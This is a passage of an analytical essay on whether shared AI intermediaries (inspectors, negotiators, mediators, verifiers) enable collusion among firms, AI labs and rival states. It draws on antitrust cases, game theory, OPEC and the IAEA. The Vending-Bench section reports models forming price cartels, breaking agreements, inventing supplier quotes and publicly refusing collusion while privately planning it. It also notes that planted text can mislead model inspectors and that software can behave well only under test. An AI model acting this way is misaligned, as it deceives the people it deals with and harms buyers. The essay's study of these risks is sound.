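If the main worry is that human evaluators learn too much, an AI model might do the inspection instead. In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible with Cryptography*, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) proposed that people who don't trust each other could use a capable model as their go-between. Cryptographic methods can already let two millionaires find out who is richer without revealing their wealth, but these methods become impractical when the question requires judgement about large amounts of messy information, such as whether a lab's emails and training logs match its public statements.

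Under the proposal, each party would submit its private data to a model in a closed environment. The parties would agree beforehand what the model may look at and what kind of answer it may give. The model would keep no memory of the data. For example, two labs could ask whether each had used less than a certain amount of computing power for training, and receive only a yes or no.

Using a model as the evaluator would remove several ways a human might leak plans, such as taking a job at another lab or mentioning a release date in conversation. The model could also inspect material that is off limits to METR, such as model architecture, because no outsider would see it. Since its answer would contain no trade secrets, the labs would have less reason to demand redactions.

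The number of questions would need a limit too. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the remaining possibilities, so nine are enough to identify a rival's release date within a given year. One fixed question a month would reveal far less.

The method also lacks the mathematical guarantees of cryptography, because a model can make mistakes and a lab might plant text in its files to mislead the model. The parties must trust whoever built the model, and the most capable models come from the labs under inspection.

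Even a perfect inspector would not remove the risk of collusion. In the example above, a joint slowdown survives if the labs discover cheating within four months, and they could do that with only a monthly message on whether everyone has complied. They don't need to know who cheated, because under a grim trigger they all start racing after any breach. Secrecy might even strengthen the agreement, as Sugaya and Wolitzky found for cartels that divide up markets.

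Giving labs only very limited answers may not protect them legally either. The Third Circuit revived the Atlantic City suit even though the hotels apparently never saw one another's figures. By that reasoning, labs with a private pacing agreement could face legal trouble even if the inspector only ever told them "yes".

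## Could a common AI negotiator or coordinator become a hub?

An inspector only checks whether rivals keep to terms they already have. Rivals could also use a shared AI program as a negotiator, to settle those terms, or as a coordinator, which would continue to recommend or make decisions for them.

Suppose the ten cement sellers hire a negotiator, and it persuades them all to accept $60. The terms themselves are an agreement to fix prices, so a court would not have to look for a rim. The deal would also be fragile. If fuel became more expensive, the sellers would have to negotiate again, and nobody would be watching for secret discounts. A coordinator avoids both problems by continually monitoring orders and adjusting the price, without any seller having to approve terms. It therefore works much like pricing software, and it helps a cartel more than a negotiator does while leaving less evidence.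 In practice, a negotiator becomes almost a coordinator if it handles every contract for the same rivals month after month.

### A mediator that acts for its clients

Game theorists have studied coordinators that make decisions on players' behalf. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes Monderer and Tennenholtz's model, in which each player decides whether to send a message to a mediator. The mediator acts for the players that send one, and the others act for themselves. The mediator has a plan for every group of players that might do so. Ten players can form 1,023 such groups, although one simple rule can cover them all.

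Consider two AI labs that each choose whether to develop new models slowly or fast. The table gives one lab's payoff.

| One lab's choice | Rival goes slow | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 3 | 0 |
| Fast | 4 | 1 |

Each lab does better by going fast, whatever its rival does. Both therefore go fast and get 1 each, even though each would get 3 if both went slowly.

With a mediator, each lab can play slow, play fast, or delegate its choice. If both labs delegate, the mediator plays slow for both. If only one delegates, the mediator plays fast for that lab.

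| One lab's choice | Rival delegates | Rival goes slow by itself | Rival goes fast by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Go slow by itself | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Go fast by itself | 1 | 4 | 1 |

If the rival delegates, a lab gets 3 by delegating too, 1 by going fast and 0 by going slow. Neither lab gains by leaving, so it is an equilibrium for both to delegate. It is also an equilibrium for both to go fast by themselves, since neither gains by delegating alone. But a lab never gets less by delegating than by going fast or slow itself.

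Without a mediator, the labs would need repeated play to reach the same result. Under a grim trigger with discount factor δ, staying slow would be worthwhile when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 1/3. The mediator makes this condition unnecessary because it carries out the threat in the same round, so a lab can't gain by cheating before the others respond.

A coordinator that only recommends actions is much weaker. *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (2015) describes mediators whose suggestions players may follow or use in some other way. In a single round, a lab that was advised to go slow and expected its rival to follow the same advice would go fast and get a payoff of 4. Such a coordinator still needs repeated play and a way to detect cheating.

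Full delegation is realistic for prices, as GuestRev's autopilot setting shows, but it would be much harder for AI development. The program would have to control a lab's computers, and the lab would have to be unable to train a model anywhere else.

Some mediators can also respond to what non-clients do, as in *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021). Suppose that when only one lab delegates, the mediator copies the other lab's choice. The independent lab now gets 3 by going slow and 1 by going fast, so it goes slow even though it never signed up. The hotel program that matched every price cut immediately would likewise give a hotel that didn't use it a reason not to cut prices.

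### What the payoffs leave out

The same tables describe two hotels setting prices if "slow" becomes "a high price" and "fast" becomes "a low price". Delegating is still an equilibrium, and both hotels charge the high price. Their guests pay more, but the tables don't include the guests' payoffs because the guests are not players. Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that every symmetric game has a mediated equilibrium that maximises social welfare, but they define social welfare as the players' total payoff.

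Suppose the high price costs guests 5 in total. The hotels' joint payoff rises from 2 to 6, a gain of 4, so hotels and guests together are worse off by 1. Now suppose that slower AI development also makes customers worse off by 5, because they wait longer for better models, but reduces the expected harm from accidents by 8. Outsiders then gain 3, in addition to the labs' gain of 4. The mediator and the players' incentives are identical in the two cases, so a regulator can't use them to decide whether to allow the arrangement. The regulator would have to estimate the effects on outsiders, which is very difficult for AI accidents.

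The tables also omit competitors that never join. If a third lab kept going fast and took customers from the other two, slowing down might no longer be worth 3 to each of them.

The mediator's rule could itself be evidence of an agreement, because each hotel gets the high price only if its rival signs up too. Harrington treats a similar conditional promise by a developer as an invitation to collude. A hotel that delegated without knowing the rule would have a better defence, but also less reason to delegate.

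### What a negotiator learns

To negotiate well, an agent needs to know the worst terms its client would accept, what the client would do if the talks failed, and often the client's plans for the coming months. A firm would be very reluctant to share this information with a competitor.

For example, two contractors might bid for the same road repair. Contractor A would do the job for as little as $70,000 and contractor B for $80,000. An agent that works only for A has to estimate B's limit and might bid $75,000 to be safe. An agent that works for both has access to B's $80,000 limit, so it can bid $79,000 for A, and the town pays $4,000 more.

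The town is worse off, but this is hardly a conspiracy between A and B. B gained nothing and probably never agreed to let its agent use its limit to help a competitor. B's complaint is that the agent betrayed a confidence.

Suppose instead that the town repairs a road every month, that B is cheaper on some jobs and A on others, and that both know how their agent works. Each contractor gives up its secrets in return for the benefit of the other's. This looks much more like a rim, and it is close to what the Atlantic City guests alleged. Using one client's secrets to shape another's offer probably creates a rim only when the clients understand and accept that it works in both directions. If the agent also has B bid $100,000 so that A can win at $99,000, and B goes along, the arrangement is ordinary bid-rigging.

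A negotiator's proposal can also reveal a secret by accident. Suppose two labs each tell a negotiator the longest delay they would accept before releasing a new model, and both know it will propose the longest delay acceptable to both. Lab A says 90 days. If the negotiator then proposes 60, A learns that B's limit is exactly 60, while B learns only that A's limit is at least 60.

Even failed talks can weaken competition. If lab A learns from the negotiator that lab B is short of chips and can't release anything before May, A can take its time until then without losing customers to B.

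### Vending machines run by language models

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* test, language models each run a simulated vending-machine business for a year and are ranked by their final bank balance. In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another. Some of the best-documented price agreements between AI agents come from these games.

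In an early example, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. Andon Labs later tested newer models in three line-ups.

| Results published | Models in each game | Games | Price agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | 5 | Only Fable 5 proposed any; Opus 4.8 accepted, GPT-5.5 never did |
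| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | 6 | Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | 4 | None |

The competitors in these games used different models, although Anthropic made two of the three in the June games. They wrote to each other directly, without a shared intermediary, and their agreements were conventional explicit collusion. The agreements are therefore evidence of whether models are willing to fix prices, but they provide little evidence of what a hub would add.

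The July games show how price agreements can fail without a coordinator to enforce them. In one game, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks that cost $1.50 a bottle. After its rivals agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and it matched the cut the next day. Sol then complained to the simulated management and demanded a penalty for Opus 5. Across the six games, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with competitors, Sol two and Kimi K3 one.

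A mediator that controlled all three machines would have prevented Sol's price cut, or matched it before any customer noticed. But the games probably exaggerate how quickly a cartel collapses. The models' task was to make more money than the others, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), and a cartel that raises everyone's profit equally doesn't help anyone win. In a test of Claude Mythos Preview, the prompt included a threat to shut down underperforming agents, according to *Andon Labs*, an online summary of the company's work. Real shop owners usually care more about their own profit than about earning more than their competitors.

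Opus 5 also tried to become a hub itself. It began selling goods wholesale to its competitors and offered discounts only to those that kept to retail prices that suited it. It threatened to start a price war with those that refused. Toys "R" Us had used its position as a customer in a similar way, but to press its suppliers rather than its competitors.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) adds detail to the June results, reporting that Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude. That explains only part of the difference, because the share of its emails about coordination was also more than double Opus 4.8's.

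All these numbers are small, and the models recognized that they were in a simulation. The tendency to collude also rises and falls from one release to the next. In May, Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 joined fewer cartels than earlier models (*Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, 2026), but Fable 5 and Opus 5 later colluded more. If firms relied on one coordinator, an update could therefore change how it treated their competitors.

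The models also bargained with suppliers, and their conduct there was no better in the September games. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that all three models deceived suppliers. In one solo run, Opus 5.5 paid $1.35 for a soda but told a second supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price its first supplier had refused to give. The second supplier matched the false price. In another solo run, it multiplied the prices it had actually paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as an old supplier's price list.

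An agent that negotiated for several rivals would not need to invent such quotes, because it would know what the others paid. It could still lie to its clients about who else was joining. Apple truthfully told publishers how many had signed, but a negotiator willing to invent a supplier's quote might tell each of five firms that the other four had accepted. Each would then join, believing its competitors already had, and the lie would have created a cartel.

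### Would an honest agent refuse?

One objection is that these are faults of particular models, and that a well-trained agent would refuse to fix prices. The September games support this objection: Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. An agent can evidently do well in this market without a cartel, since GPT-6 Sol didn't collude either and won three of the four games. It finished with an average of $10,530, compared with $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. However, Opus 5.5 faced different opponents from Opus 5, so training may not be the only reason they behaved differently.

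A model's verbal refusal to collude can also leave its prices unchanged. NeuronFeed's *claude fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* reports that Fable 5 turned down one cartel invitation with "I can't and won't enter into any agreement to fix prices" while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. In another run, it ruled out price-fixing as unethical and illegal, then considered proposing a price agreement that "could pass as 'market stabilization'". According to TechRepublic, Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing might violate the Sherman Act but later proposed price floors and dividing up products.

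Telling agents not to collude may not be enough either. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language models act as competing firms that each chose how much of several products to make. In earlier work on this kind of market, such firms had divided the products between them without exchanging messages. They tested three pairings of identical models and three of different ones, with 90 runs in each condition. Severe collusion occurred in half the runs without rules, and a written ban in the prompt did not reliably reduce it. Outside monitoring with penalties reduced it to 5.6% of runs.

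Even an agent that is honest, reveals no client's secrets and advises each client only on how to earn the most within the law may keep prices high if it serves two competing hotels. If the payoffs from the game are daily profits, each hotel earns 30 when both keep the high price for ten days. If hotel A cuts its price and hotel B follows the next day, A earns 4 on the first day and 1 on each of the other nine days, for a total of 13. If B takes a week to follow, A earns 31, slightly more than if it had kept the high price.

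An adviser that works only for hotel A has to guess how quickly hotel B would respond to a price cut, and it may decide to risk one. A shared adviser doesn't have to guess, because it also advises B and would tell B to match the cut the next morning. Its honest advice to each hotel is therefore to keep the price high. Guests pay more than they would if the hotels had separate, less certain advisers, even though neither hotel has agreed to anything.

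A separate adviser could also recommend against a price cut if it expected the rival to respond quickly. Bichler and colleagues observe that language-model agents may pass up a profitable price cut because they expect it to lower the rival's later prices. Sharing an adviser removes the uncertainty that might otherwise lead one hotel to try the cut.

It is unclear whether the law permits such an adviser. Under *Gibson*, each hotel could probably hire it, and it doesn't pool nonpublic data, which the Atlantic City program allegedly did. It relies only on information about what it will recommend next. To lower the price, it would have to give each hotel advice predicted to cost that hotel money, for the benefit of guests, who are not its clients. A developer could design it to do that, but hotels would then have a reason to buy a different program.

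## Does the comparison hold for rival states?

Hotels that agree to keep their rates high risk a lawsuit, but governments can sign a treaty that limits what each of them produces, and usually no court can stop them. Rival states that share an intermediary therefore have little reason to hide the agreement between them (the "rim" of a hub-and-spoke arrangement). They may publish and ratify it as a treaty.

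Antitrust law rarely reaches governments. In 1978 an American machinists' union sued the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) for fixing oil prices. The trial judge dismissed the case, mainly because foreign governments had immunity. In 1981 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal for a different reason, that US judges should not rule on the official acts of other states.

Many agreements between rival states benefit nearly everyone. A treaty that limits nuclear warheads restricts output just as a cartel does, but few people want states to compete to build more of them. Proof that rivals agreed to hold back is therefore weak evidence that they did anything wrong. It matters more whom the agreement harms, and those people may live in states that never signed it or have no vote in the states that did.

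The OPEC Secretariat and the International Atomic Energy Agency both check whether governments keep to agreed limits. The Secretariat monitors oil production on behalf of a cartel, while the agency's checks help to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons.

### OPEC's secretariat

OPEC's members and several other oil producers, including Russia, set production quotas for most participating countries. Like any cartel member, each country is tempted to cheat, and may also understate its output. In 1984 OPEC hired a Dutch accounting firm to audit its members, but some would not show the firm their books.

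OPEC's secretariat now relies on "secondary sources", outside firms such as Argus Media and Kpler that estimate each country's output, partly by tracking tankers. It averages their estimates and publishes the results every month next to members' own figures. A committee of ministers compares the averages with the quotas and asks any country that has exceeded its quota to compensate with extra cuts later. The ministers also choose the sources, and in February 2025 they replaced the US government's energy statistics agency and the consultancy Rystad Energy with three other firms.

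This system detects cheating better than it prevents it. The political scientist Jeff Colgan found in *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that OPEC as a whole exceeded its quotas 96% of the time between 1982 and 2009. In March 2025 the secondary sources put Kazakhstan's output at about 1.85 million barrels a day, 26% above its quota of 1.47 million. Compliance has sometimes been much better. In mid-2018 the larger OPEC+ group cut output by nearly 50% more than it had promised, though partly because Venezuela's oil industry was collapsing.

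A delay of a month or two is short enough to sustain a cartel of ten equal sellers in the earlier formula. OPEC's difficulty is that Saudi Arabia loses a great deal of money when it punishes a cheat by raising its own output until the price falls, as it did in 1986 and 2020. A country that exceeds its quota modestly can therefore reasonably expect the Saudis to tolerate it. Colgan concluded that OPEC barely restrained its members at all. That may go too far for later years, since a country that exceeds its quota by 10% is still holding back if it would otherwise have exceeded it by 30%.

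### The International Atomic Energy Agency

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, lets five of its members keep nuclear weapons and bars the rest from having them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that the others do not turn civilian nuclear material into bombs. Each of these states declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where. Inspectors then count and weigh the material, take samples, seal containers and install cameras.

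The IAEA aims to detect the loss of roughly enough material for one bomb, which it sets at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. If the material is nearly ready for use in a weapon, the agency aims to detect the loss within a month, because a state might need only weeks to convert it. A cartel needs to catch cheats quickly for a similar reason, but the IAEA must also look for material that a state never declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside the sites they had been visiting. Many states have since accepted an additional protocol that gives inspectors more information and wider access.

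The agency's standard agreement forbids it to pass one state's industrial secrets to another. Only staff who need the detailed findings see them, while other governments mostly learn whether the agency found anything wrong. A state may also reject individual inspectors. If the agency can't confirm that a state has met its obligations, it tells its 35-member board, which can refer the state to the UN Security Council.

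Treaty members therefore learn little more about each other than the plasterboard makers learned from their consultant's totals. This is enough to reassure a state that its neighbours are not building a bomb, so it has less reason to build one itself. Argentina and Brazil, once nuclear rivals, valued this assurance enough to set up their own joint inspectorate in 1991.

Critics mainly complain that the system protects the states that already have weapons. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the IAEA does not count their warheads, and it inspects only civilian sites that they volunteer. Jaswant Singh, later India's foreign minister, called this "nuclear apartheid" in 1998, shortly after India tested its own bombs. He was right that the obligations are unequal, but most states without weapons have joined anyway, probably in part because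 they would be less safe if their neighbours had them too.

### What an AI verifier would measure

Most proposals for verifying an AI agreement start with chips, which resemble enriched uranium in some ways. Few companies can make the most advanced ones, and training a leading model takes tens of thousands of them in data centres that use as much electricity as a town.

An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ in practice during training. At that lower rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take 100,000 chips about 29 days. An inspector who knows where the chips are can work out how large a run their owner could have completed since the last visit.

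The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on AI that surpasses humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations, monitoring those above 10²², and requiring any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. At the speed above, 16 chips would need about five years to reach the banned threshold. A state might still connect many small hidden groups, so inspectors would also have to trace chips from the factory.

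Counting chips does not show what they are used for, because the same data centre can train a new model or answer questions with an old one. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower protection. A state would have to defeat all six to be sure of hiding a violation. But much of the technology has yet to be built or tested against a determined opponent. Harack, Trager and colleagues are more optimistic in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), concluding that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology.

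A new international agency could do the checking, or the two states could inspect each other. Either way, an AI model would be most useful inside the data centre, where it could read code and logs that no foreign inspector may see. The trusted model proposed by Shumailov and colleagues would fit here, as it could report whether each large job was of a permitted kind and reveal nothing else. But neither China nor the United States would trust a model built by the other with its military secrets. Each state could supply a model, and human inspectors could step in when the models disagreed, although the same misleading text might fool both.

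A limit on computing power also loosens over time as researchers find more efficient methods. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months. If that continued, after two years a state could train a model within the limit that would have needed eight times the limit at the start. Someone would have to keep lowering the limit to make up for this. If the verifier recommended each reduction, it would become a coordinator with considerable influence over how fast the technology advanced everywhere.

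### The US–China dialogue

No such agency exists for AI, and the two governments best placed to create one have only begun to talk. When Amodei called on US labs in September 2026 to slow down, the state-owned China Daily compared the proposed coordination to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*.

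The editorial was about three American companies, not a treaty. It was also self-interested, since Amodei had asked Washington for tighter limits on China's access to chips. In the longer extracts quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, the editorial accuses the companies of trying to slow China's progress and keep investors enthusiastic. But the objection does not depend on China's motives. The first parties to an agreement can set its limits just above what they have already achieved, so that newcomers can never catch up. China Daily welcomed the planned talks with Washington and did not reject cooperation itself. On the day of the editorial, a Chinese standards body warned that AI showed a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement", the danger that Amodei had described.

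The US and China held their first AI dialogue later that month, as part of their regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi Jinping visited Washington, they announced that the dialogue would continue and that they would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council called it the "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

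US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel, which incidents they would report on it, or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

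Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must take part in any major military decision involving AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. On the day of the meeting, Trump told a summit of Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*.

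The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed November 27 for the next round of their AI dialogue. It is unclear whether that round took place. In early December, Trump and Xi were days away from another meeting, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

The two governments have therefore agreed to talk and to warn each other, but have not publicly agreed to any verifiable limit on AI development. Their incident channel has no intermediary.

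### What states would have to reveal

If the two governments did agree on a limit, a verifier would hold more dangerous information than a pricing program does. A competitor might use a list of hotels' prices to win customers, but an enemy could use a list of a country's data centres to choose what to bomb. Governments also have reason to fear that inspectors will spy on them. In the 1990s, US intelligence used a UN commission's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. States are therefore likely to insist on a verifier that reveals almost nothing except whether each side has complied, even though the same arrangement among firms could be a well-designed cartel.

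States also need an intermediary less than firms do. A cement seller can't see its rivals' order books, but a government can probably find a very large data centre with its own satellites and spies. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missiles under their arms treaties without a shared inspector. For AI, a shared verifier would be most useful inside the data centre, because satellites can't show whether a computing job is permitted or forbidden.

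### Retaliation outside the market

A cement seller usually punishes a rival by cutting the price of cement, but a state can respond to a secret training run with tariffs, chip controls or a ban on mineral exports. These extra ways to retaliate may make an AI agreement easier to sustain. *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990) shows how firms that compete in several markets can sustain collusion in one by threatening to retaliate in the others.

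Suppose a state would gain $100 billion from a secret training run, while the AI agreement is worth $5 billion a year to it. With a discount factor of 0.9 a year, the future benefits it would lose by cheating are worth

5 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = $45 billion,

so it cheats. Now suppose it also has a trade truce with its rival, worth $10 billion a year, which it could gain $20 billion by breaking. The future of the truce is worth $90 billion. If a breach of either agreement ends both, a cheat might as well break both, which gains it $120 billion and costs it $135 billion. It therefore keeps both agreements.

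The United States and China already link AI and trade to some extent, since their first AI dialogue was part of trade talks. They also retaliate across markets. After Washington tightened its chip controls in November, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, and the suspension of China's ban on exporting several critical minerals to the United States was due to expire that month, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Linking agreements is risky because a dispute over chips could also end an AI agreement that both sides had kept.

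A false alarm could do far more harm between states than between hotels. Suppose an AI inspector checks 1,000 facilities a month and wrongly reports a violation in 0.1% of its checks, or about once a month. If a real violation happens only once in five years, there are about 60 false alarms for each real violation. A mediator that punishes immediately works well in the game where two labs choose to go slow or fast. Two nuclear powers would want people to investigate before anyone retaliated, and that delay would give a cheat more time.

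EconoTimes cites a related warning by Christopher LaRoche in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Because the United States and China have no shared idea of which incidents to report or how to respond, one of them could mistake a technical failure for an attack. A trusted verifier that could quickly establish what had happened might prevent this.

Even a correct finding can come at a dangerous moment. On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board declared that Iran had breached its obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency. Israel had prepared the attack well before the vote, so the finding probably did not cause it. But the agency lost much of its ability to track Iran's nuclear material just when other governments most wanted to know where the material was.

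### States and people outside the agreement

If the US and China agreed to pace AI development, India or Brazil could raise China Daily's objection against both governments, complaining that the two countries with the strongest models had frozen the race while they were ahead. Xi made a similar argument on behalf of developing countries in July, warning that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices" (quoted in The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026).

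Outsiders would be worse off in one respect than under a cartel of firms, because states that control the supply of chips can refuse to sell them to countries that stay out, while a cement cartel can't lawfully stop imports. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would also permit cyber operations or, in extreme cases, military force to stop a country from building superintelligence.

Whether outsiders would gain overall depends on how dangerous AI is. Suppose slower development costs a country outside the agreement $20 billion in lost growth, and an AI disaster would cost it $2 trillion. If the delay lowers the chance of disaster by two percentage points, the country avoids $40 billion in expected harm and comes out $20 billion ahead. If the chance falls by only half a point, the country avoids $10 billion and ends up $10 billion worse off. The two leading states would have little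 reason to weigh these effects on other countries. Like OPEC's customers, those countries would have no vote on the limit, unless the verifier had a broad membership, as the IAEA does.

People inside the member states may have no more say. Two governments could limit the models that companies sell to the public while exempting their own surveillance or military systems. A verifier would then correctly report that both had complied, even though neither had restricted the uses its citizens had most reason to fear.

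### No court above the members

American buyers who overpay because of a cartel can sue for three times their loss, and a court can order the firms to stop. A cartel member also has a reason to confess, because the Justice Department's leniency programme can spare it from prosecution. States face nothing equivalent. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. A referral to the UN Security Council might put pressure on a small country, but the United States and China can each veto any binding measure against themselves.

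Rival states can't enforce an agreement in court, but neither can firms in a cartel. Unlike those firms, states face no authority ready to break up a harmful agreement. If a shared verifier leaked a small state's secrets, overlooked violations by its two most powerful clients or recommended limits that preserved their lead, outsiders would have few ways to respond. They could not easily sue the governments, as the machinists' union found when it sued OPEC. They probably could not sue the verifier either, because international organisations usually have immunity in national courts. AC-Treuhand had no such immunity when the European Commission fined it.

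## Which safeguards work on a shared intermediary?

Firms, unlike states, answer to courts, but a court usually acts only after buyers have overpaid for years. Companies and regulators can try to prevent this harm by restricting what a hub does. A hub can pool its clients' private data, give them a common price to aim for, detect cheating and organise punishment. Most safeguards interfere with only one or two of these functions.

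### Old data and averages

From the 1990s until 2023, the US antitrust agencies promised not to challenge certain surveys of competitors' prices and wages, except in extraordinary circumstances. They wrote this "safety zone" for hospitals and doctors, but firms in other industries relied on it too. A third party, such as a consultant or trade association, had to run the survey, and the data had to be more than three months old. At least five competitors had to contribute to each published figure, and none could account for more than 25% of it. The figures had to be general enough that no reader could work out what any one contributor charged or paid.

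The age limit mainly delays the detection of cheating. In the earlier example with a discount factor of 0.98 a month, a cartel of ten sellers survives if it responds to cheating within five months, so data three months old are recent enough. A cartel of 20 would fail with data that old, because it has to respond within two months. RealPage's decree sets a limit of 12 months for training data. In the same example, a 12-month delay is too long for a cartel of five but not for a cartel of four. Old data can also show how strongly buyers react to price. This reaction changes slowly, so a hub can still use old data to choose a common price.

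Requiring a minimum number of contributors protects each one's figures from the others. If only two hotels contribute and the average rate is $110, the hotel that charged $120 knows that the other charged $100. With five contributors, it learns only the average of the other four. But an average can still reveal that somebody cheated. If five cement sellers have agreed on $60 and the average falls to $58, they all know that somebody broke the agreement. Under a grim trigger, they all respond by abandoning the agreement permanently, which doesn't require knowing who cheated.

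These conditions suited a consultant who sends out a wage survey. A pricing program can turn the data directly into a recommended price without sending its clients any figures about competitors. The Justice Department withdrew the safety zone in February 2023, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) followed in July. Doha Mekki, then a senior official in the department's Antitrust Division, argued that machine learning and pricing algorithms can make even old data valuable to competitors. The withdrawal did not make such surveys illegal, but firms can no longer count on the agencies not to challenge them.

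### Firewalls and separate instances

A firewall between clients protects their trade secrets, but it does not restrain a hub that sees all their data. In July 2026, the Third Circuit revived the Atlantic City guests' suit even though the hotels apparently received only recommended rates. A firewall may even help a cartel. Sugaya and Wolitzky showed that a member that can't see its rivals' prices and sales has more trouble working out where cheating would be profitable. A regulator that orders a firewall could therefore remove information that might have led clients to compete, while leaving the hub all the information it needs to coordinate them.

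A stricter safeguard is to divide the hub so that each client gets its own staff or its own instance of an AI model (a separate running copy with its own files and memory). In the earlier road-repair example, an agent that worked only for contractor A could not look up contractor B's lowest price and would have to guess it. Separating the staff or instances stops the hub from pooling private data, as long as nobody passes the data between them.

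The wall does much less about the other functions. Staff on both sides may have the same boss, whose bonus depends on both clients' profits. Two instances of one model have the same tendencies from training, and the developer can give both the same minimum price or retrain them on every client's results. Fish and colleagues' two copies of GPT-4 were in effect separate instances, and their prices still rose well above the competitive level. Giving each client a different developer's model may not help either, because Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that mixed pairs of models colluded about as much as matching pairs.

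### Freedom to refuse

A client that can reject a recommendation can undercut its rivals, so the hub can't impose a high price on everyone. This freedom means little if rejecting a recommendation takes more work than accepting it, as the government alleged of RealPage's software. A client also gains very little from cutting its price if the hub sees the cut at once and advises the others to match it the next morning. The right to refuse is therefore more effective if the hub is barred from using one client's refusals to advise another.

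Even then, clients may not want to refuse. Suppose ten cement sellers each earn $160 a week at the recommended price of $60 and have a weekly discount factor of 0.998. Each seller values its place in the cartel at $160/0.002 = $80,000. Refusing the recommendation once would earn a seller about $1,600 but start a price war, so it would follow the recommendation even if rejecting it took a single click.

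### Outside monitors and cryptographic proofs

An outside monitor can read a hub's code and contracts, and might find a rule that limits price cuts. But *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) describes weaknesses in inspection. Expert review is expensive and can expose trade secrets, and a neural network's code reveals little about how it will behave. A monitor can instead feed the program simulated data and watch what it recommends, but no set of tests covers every situation. A developer can also write a program that behaves well only during tests, as Volkswagen did with its emissions software.

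Cryptography can at least protect the trade secrets. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A hub could first publish a digital fingerprint of its program, so that any later change would be detectable. It could then attach a proof to each hotel's recommended rate, showing that the program had used only that hotel's records and public prices. For large AI models, generating such proofs still takes far more computing power than generating the recommendation itself.

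A proof of this kind would stop the hub from secretly pooling data, but it would not show that the approved program preserves competition. It could also help a cartel if every hotel received proof that all the others had charged the recommended rate, because the cartel would then have all the monitoring it needed without any private figures leaking. Sending the proofs only to a regulator would avoid this. For AI labs, that would work under a public rule that the regulator enforces, but not under a private pacing agreement, which depends on each lab learning whether the others comply.

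### Auditing prices for regret

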